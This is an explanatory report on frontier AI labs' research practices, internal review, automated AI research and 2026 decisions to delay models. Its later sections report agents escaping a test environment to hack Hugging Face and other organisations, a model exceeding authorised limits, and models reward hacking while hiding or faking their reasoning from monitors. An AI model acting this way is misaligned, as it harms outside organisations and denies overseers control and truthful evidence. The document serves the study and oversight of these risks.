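The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Some were competitors' models or half-finished ones, but hundreds came from the team's own experiments. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off, partly because of the tests the team had chosen, and training surged in the last few weeks. The project used 100 to 600 GPUs at a time, and Lambert still calls compute the main bottleneck. The next was a shortage of people willing to keep doing tedious data experiments, although these nearly always led to quick improvements.

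A frontier lab probably also relies on small models, makes hundreds of attempts, sees its gains slow and does tedious work on data, but Lambert's numbers apply less well. He published them partly to learn from friends at frontier labs how typical they were. His team used about ten target evaluations, where a frontier lab uses hundreds, and it did no pretraining. He found that results carried over very well from small models to large ones, but he was working with finished models from one family, so this is weak evidence about whether a new pretraining idea would carry over. Reasoning models have since made post-training harder, because they generate long answers during training and need more memory and better infrastructure.

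After Tülu 3, Ai2's researchers had other interests and didn't move straight on to a Tülu 4, whereas a company whose revenue depends on the next model has no such break.

### How training projects fail

Most of the failures on Lambert's list begin with people who put other goals ahead of the model's performance. A manager may insist on including every team member's work in the final product, even where it makes the model worse, so that each can claim a contribution. A team with nothing useful to add may force its way into a project because the company considers the project important. Lambert also warns against senior directors who block a model's release until it meets targets for their own area.

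Other failures come from choosing goals poorly. A lab that trains too many models for each real improvement spreads its attention thinly, so he recommends training fewer models on a fixed schedule. A team that fixates on one evaluation may raise that score while harming or ignoring the model's other abilities.

Leaders can also order a team to adopt a technique without experimental support. Lambert concedes that this sometimes works, because so many techniques still improve models, but he thinks it sets a bad precedent. OpenAI's leaders pushed reasoning models despite doubts within the company, and the models succeeded, which shows how hard it is to judge such decisions at the time. The practical difference between a sound bet and a bad order may be whether the leaders would have stopped if the experiments had kept failing.

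Lambert's advice rests partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier labs, which readers can't check. He also judged culture partly by results. He placed Google among the labs that had learned to pass evidence up from the people training the models, and described Meta as still searching for that culture. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's models above Google's. Perhaps both cultures had changed, but it is also possible that people think well of a lab's culture mainly when its models are ahead.

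### How much of the research AI agents do

Since Tülu 3, labs have handed much of the routine work to AI agents. Anthropic measures this on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

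"Leads" is a misleading word for this, since a person still writes the prompt and so decides the task. Anthropic's own models also rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model that overrates its own part would raise the figure, though this alone seems less likely to explain such a large rise in six months.

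In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It includes time agents spend on failed approaches.

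OpenAI's data on outcomes are more useful. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The company also recorded more experiments per researcher than ever before, though its supply of compute had grown too.

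None of these figures measures how much faster the models are improving. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double her speed, as long as she kept doing the same mix of work. Kwa, a researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, ran the code figures through several economic models, and in every one, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the quality of the code had not fallen, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

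Staff give much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees put their productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate such gains.

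The strongest outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main measurement, which is that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

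METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this estimate was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, a rule holding training compute to its previous rate of growth would not have prevented the acceleration.

The acceleration may be smaller than it appears. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions on the grounds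 that the details might show others how to go faster.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR was more cautious. It saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Staff told METR that AI contributed to research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Doubling the speed of people who still direct the work is a large change, but we can't infer from it when they could stop directing the work.

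Later in November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies the industry and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from a lab's, but the result is a useful check on figures from inside the labs.

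### What is left for managers

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a very small share of what its agents write, but this is weaker evidence that people make the important decisions than it seems, because such a decision can take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

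Agents are also getting better at small research choices. Anthropic compared the next step its models chose in a research session with the step the human chose. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Choosing the next experiment is still much easier than deciding which of two large programmes should get the chips for the next three months. Decisions about allocating chips have fewer precedents to learn from, and their results may take most of a year to appear.

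Faster experiments may make managers more important for a while. If agents help each researcher test several times as many ideas, more ideas will compete for the same few pretraining runs, and the small group that chooses among them will have more evidence to weigh in the same time. People also have to check what the agents produce, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

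## Reviewing research inside the lab

Labs check their own research through internal peer review, which includes code review, the bottleneck at Anthropic. Colleagues may also question the plan for an experiment, repeat its result, decide whether to share it outside the lab, or try to prove a safety finding wrong. Rival labs would rely on these checks too if they all agreed to slow down once a model reached some dangerous ability. Each would depend at first on what the others reported about their own models, so a poorly checked report could mislead all of them.

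### Five points at which a colleague can object

Reviewers first assess the plan, before anyone uses the chips. In the earlier example of adding computer code to the training data, a reviewer might ask what the extra code will replace. If it replaces low-quality web pages, the model might improve because those pages are gone rather than because of the added code. The reviewer is usually whoever grants the compute, so a small experiment may get no review, while researchers proposing a large one have to convince research leaders, who can stop it by giving the chips to somebody else. Labs have said very little in public about how formal this review is.

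In code review, the researcher submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared code. A colleague reads it and can comment, ask for corrections or approve it. Many companies set up their software so that nobody can merge a change (add it to the main version) without approval. A careful reviewer might notice that some test questions have leaked into the training data, but code review won't show whether the experiment was worth running.

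Somebody should also replicate a result before the change behind it enters the main model. Training involves random choices, so repeating a run with the same code shows whether the first result was luck, but it also repeats any bug. Having a second person write the code afresh is a better check but takes more work. Testing an idea at several model sizes also helps, because a fluke is unlikely to survive every test, though a bug might. The people who assemble the main training run can leave out a change they don't believe in. How often frontier labs replicate results independently isn't public.

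After the research is done, managers, lawyers and communications staff decide whether the paper can be published outside the company. A refusal limits what outsiders know, but colleagues can still use the result in the next model.

Finally, a separate team can challenge a safety finding before executives rely on it. The team looks for things the tests missed or conclusions that go further than the evidence. It usually only advises, so executives can go ahead despite a critical review, though they may face some embarrassment if the review later becomes public.

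### Compared with peer review at a journal

Journals and conferences send a paper to researchers at other institutions to review. The table compares this external review with the five internal checks. Its entries describe the usual pattern, because labs differ and few publish their rules.

| Review | Independence | Anonymity | Speed | Access to data | Reviewer's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment plan | Low: often the author's own managers | None | Days | Full, but there are no results yet | May want the chips for another project |
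| Code | Low: usually a teammate | None | Hours to days | Full | Wants the project to finish, and will need approvals in return |
| Replication | Higher if another team does it | None | Days to weeks | Full | Wants the main model to improve |
| Paper approval | Low: managers protect the company's interests | Authors may not know who objected | Days to months | Full, if reviewers ask for it | Company secrets and reputation |
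| Safety challenge | Moderate: a separate team with the same employer | None | Weeks | Broad | Job is to find faults, but may own company shares |
| Journal or conference | High | Reviewers usually anonymous | Months | Often only the paper | Little in the result, though may be a competitor |

Internal reviewers' main advantage is that they can open the code and rerun the experiment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Well-informed colleagues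 should be able to judge research more reliably.

But reviewers inside the lab have more to lose by saying no than conference reviewers, who can recommend rejection and never think about the paper again. Someone who objects to a colleague's change two days before a pretraining run may delay a project on which both their bonuses depend, and everybody will know who objected.

### Who decides what outsiders may read

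The best-known dispute over paper approval happened at Google in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. One of her conditions for staying was that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

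Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. The paper later passed a conference's peer review and was published the following March. Dean's criticisms could still have been fair, since papers with gaps often pass peer review. But Gebru couldn't identify the reviewers, so she had no way to argue with them, and the managers who stopped the paper worked for a company that was building the models the paper criticised.

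By 2025 Google was restricting papers for openly commercial reasons. In April the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors wouldn't benefit from them (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers also told it that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams'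 ability to contribute to the wider field.

Delaying a paper on a new training method is ordinary business practice, and might slow the race slightly by keeping the method from rivals. It is harder to defend a delay when the paper contains evidence of a model's faults, because the model's users and labs that build similar models may need to know about them.

DeepMind may have lost some staff because of the publication rules. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 AI researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki Data, which tracks such workers. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. However, staff also told Nolan about rivals' pay offers and low morale, so the effect of the rules can't be separated from the effects of pay and morale.

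OpenAI's dispute was over its economic research. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the economic team, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED broke the story, which eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises. Anonymous sources told WIRED that at least one other member of the team had left and that OpenAI had become warier of publishing on harms such as job losses. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that he didn't want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it puts AI into the world as well as researching it. In public, a spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic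 work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

Both sides could be describing the same thing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. A finding that AI will eliminate many jobs makes a global affairs department's work harder, and researchers may choose safer questions without anyone ordering them to. The amount of review can have a similar effect. When Miles Brundage, the head of policy research, left OpenAI in October 2024, he complained that people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about.

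OpenAI has since begun to host essays that it doesn't endorse. Asirvatham and Mokski, who both manage teams at the company, state at the top of *The future of the firm* that the views are theirs and not OpenAI's. This practice makes it easier to publish an opinion, but it wouldn't help a researcher whose evidence is company data that managers don't want to release. The labs have kept hiring well-known economists, including Anton Korinek at Anthropic and Alex Imas at DeepMind. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who hopes that the companies don't want economists only to promote the companies' views.

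### A team whose job is to disagree

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to attack the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations and show by experiment how they could fail. In a talk published as *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024), the team's leader, Evan Hubinger, connected this work to the internal review that the company's safety framework then required.

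In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, and METR (2025) reviewed that argument from outside the company. According to METR's full review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and the stress-testers' draft review, and let it interview key employees.

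Anthropic then published its report alongside both reviews. Few companies publish an internal critic's objections next to their own conclusions. The report's writers responded on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that they largely agreed with the criticisms, and that they chose to publish promptly instead of waiting for everyone to agree. METR thought the exercise came significantly closer to the rigorous outside scrutiny it hoped to see, but for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

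METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk arguments in 2026. The first was a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared the stress-testers' draft and five passages it had removed from the public version. This let METR assess whether the redactions were justified. The first version of the report is dated 11 February, and METR published its review on 12 March, too late to delay the model's release in February.

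The second review covered Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating its own research. METR had no complaint about how the company presented the evidence, but recommended changes to its staff surveys, including bigger samples and more detailed answer options (METR's updated review). METR wrote one version of its review about the report as it stood and another that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was evidently willing to revise a report during a review, but this doesn't show which changes the reviewers caused.

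Outside review is still largely voluntary. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not. Mowshowitz (2026) notes this in *Anthropic Risk Report* and thinks the Trust should request one next time. Other outside checks have started, including labs testing each other's models and the work of assessors from four organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

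Stronger models are also harder to stress-test. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Even a fully independent team can miss a fault if its tools are no longer good enough to find it.

### When AI writes most of the work

If developers produce 2.09 times as many changes while total review hours stay the same, the average review time per change falls to about 48% of what it was (1/2.09).

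*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the 2.09 figure at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 active for at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company makes customer-support software and isn't an AI lab, but its engineers could use AI coding tools without spending limits, as staff at a frontier lab probably can.

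The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have kept up their careful reviewing and either approved the additional work with a click or left it to software.

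The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but such measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They would probably miss more at an AI lab. If a bug breaks a customer's screen, someone complains and an engineer reverses the change, but a bug that makes a dangerous-capability test slightly too easy to pass might never be noticed.

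Evidence from open-source software is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did, even though agents' pull requests merged faster on average.

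Some lab staff say they have largely stopped reading the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes several of them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models carry out. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, placed the company on the third step of his own scale of AI adoption, where automated checks do the reviewing and people step in only for exceptions. These are individual statements, and people who post about such things may use AI more than their colleagues, but they are consistent with the trend at the software company.

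A lab could also ask AI to review the research. Kirgis and colleagues tested this as part of a larger experiment. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and money for chips. The agents did all the engineering without human help and wrote up their findings. The original authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the agents' choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

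The agents also had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. So a manager who learns that AI has reviewed every change in a project still needs to know what the agents did about the objections.

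Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but both companies have released stronger models since.

### Signs that a review has force

Outsiders seldom see a lab's internal reviews, so the most convincing evidence they can look for is a decision that changed because a reviewer objected. A lab could publish the number of training changes, safety conclusions and papers that its reviewers rejected or sent back each year, without revealing their contents. A year with none would be suspicious, though it could also mean that researchers dropped weak work before submitting it.

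The timing of a review also matters, because a critical report that arrives after customers have the model is too late to stop the release, though it can improve the next model. Two other good signs are that a lab publishes its internal critics' objections, as Anthropic did in 2025, and that those critics still work there a year later. Outsiders can also compare how long a lab takes to publish papers with flattering and unflattering results, and check whether its economists ever publish anything its lobbyists would dislike.

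Code review leaves a record that a lab could easily summarise. The useful figure is the share of changes that a person commented on, because the share approved can stay high even if nobody reads the changes. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, human comments per line of code fell as output grew. However, once a lab knows that outsiders are watching the share of changes with human comments, its staff can raise it by writing trivial ones.

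Evidence from planted faults is harder to fake. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments, then checks whether its normal oversight catches the sabotage. This measures the share of faults caught, which is most informative if someone outside the team chooses the faults. The proposal is mainly aimed at automated monitoring, but a lab could test its human reviewers in the same way.

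Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and question the staff who approved it. The staff would have to explain the design, the results and how it might fail, without using AI to answer. If they didn't understand an important part, the lab would have to stop releasing anything that depended on it until they did. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on such a test.

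The number of audits needed to find a problem depends on how common it is. If a fraction f of the lab's work would fail an audit and auditors choose n pieces at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. When 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would do better to start with work that already looks suspicious, such as a large change that somebody approved within minutes and without comment.

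## Deciding to hold a model back

After testers and reviewers finish with a model, someone at the lab has to decide whether to keep training it, give it to staff or release it. A safety framework should settle part of that decision before anyone has a launch date to protect, by specifying which test results require the lab to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic held models back several times in 2026. Only OpenAI's delay of its Astra model clearly began with a threshold in a framework, and in the other cases executives used their own judgement.

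### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's rules on hacking show how a threshold should work. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, and as "Critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Staff test the model, and an internal Safety Advisory Group studies the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, because it could do damage before any customer has it.

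Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. Testers try to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model does reach one, staff write a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must accept the case before Google releases the model to the public. Google applies the same rule to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

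Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company originally committed outright to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

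Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy depends mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company probably publishes more of its reasoning now, but critics can no longer say that it has to stop because a safeguard is missing. They have to win an argument about how much risk is acceptable.

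The table compares the three companies. The Anthropic column is based on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, except for the entry on who decides, which comes from the 2025 policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | The level of danger described in a Risk Report | A Critical Capability Level |
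| Evidence | Capability tests, then a review of safeguards | Tests, safeguards and an overall argument about risk | Early-warning tests, then a safety case |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff, and sometimes outside reviewers | Safety staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Governance bodies inside the company |
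| Who can overrule | The board | The board | Presumably the heads of Google and Alphabet |

All three companies have kept the option of responding to what rivals do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another lab released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google warned that its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

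A government can also overrule a lab that has not chosen to hold a model back. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, and a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Thresholds also depend on tests that can distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Without such tests, the decision depends more on the judgement of the people who write the risk report. In August Anthropic published a risk report on an unreleased system called Model 2. The company was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in ability. It had no plans to release Model 2 externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's log of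 policy changes shows that the company had already started writing sabotage risk reports for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't rely solely on capability assessments.

### The delays of 2026

The table leaves out delays that a government requested. It also leaves out Google DeepMind, because its best-known delay of the year, Gemini 3.5 Pro, apparently came from trouble building the model.

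| When | Lab | What it held back | How long | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | A large part of a lead of several months |
| August | OpenAI | RL to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | None reported |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | None reported |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | None reported |
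| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it trusts its new safeguards | None reported |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | A public release planned for October |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | "Very substantial" in a close race |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Capability research with each new frontier model | 14 days per model | None reported |

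### From Hugging Face to GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when many of the agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models and data. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, about a week after Hugging Face detected an intrusion.

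Other labs then disclosed cases of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google made similar admissions in August and September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling safely. The existing rules fit the incident poorly because they dealt mostly with what customers might do with a model after release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

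In early August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes the two-week RL pause and the hold on its largest run. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. The release began two days later.

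The highest level in OpenAI's framework therefore led to a delay of about four weeks and a restricted release. That may be how the framework should work, if the safeguards were good enough by the end of August. But the company's leaders were revising the rules, judging the safeguards and planning the launch in the same month, and outsiders could do little except trust them.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. By 25 September it had stopped other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, including work on future products and much of its staff's own use. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, said the trigger came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

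OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public a few days later. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU added that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This is the best evidence from 2026 that staff can stop a release, although OpenAI didn't lose much time, since Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November.

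### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic had suspended some of its own training in August. At the end of that month, it disclosed in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered several separate decisions, which some headlines treated as one. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. And it had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces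 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the limits on release and staff use "costly delays".

Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the pretraining delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what the company was doing with the time. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using major new algorithms in training, it was also checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor. An inspector could examine most of this work. The condition for starting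 in January is vaguer. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

Under the 14-day rule, when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff must wait two weeks before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. They may use it immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. The wait gives testers time to find faults before the model writes code or chooses experiments for its successor. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait might grow longer. He wants a law that would set it at 60 to 90 days. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the rule came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

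Staff will sometimes struggle to classify a project as alignment or capabilities work. For example, using the new model to make its successor follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment, but it would also make the successor better at the tasks it is given.

### What employees think of the unreleased models

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

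The sources worried about losing control of the models and about losing the evidence that would show this had happened. During RL, a more capable model can get better at cheating for a high score. Researchers have often caught this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them. Executives would then have less reason to trust a reassuring test result.

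Two dozen anonymous sources can't tell us what most people think at companies with thousands of employees. Some worked elsewhere, and those who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. But people with more to lose have said similar things under their own names. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment". In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to prepare for pacing automated AI research, according to the policy institute IFP.

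None of the three frameworks gives ordinary employees a vote. They can advise, complain or leave. Mills found that several employees thought executives did not appreciate how severe the risks were.

An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face incident supports this. If the employees are right about the strongest models, not releasing them addresses only part of the danger.

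### Whether anyone can confirm a delay

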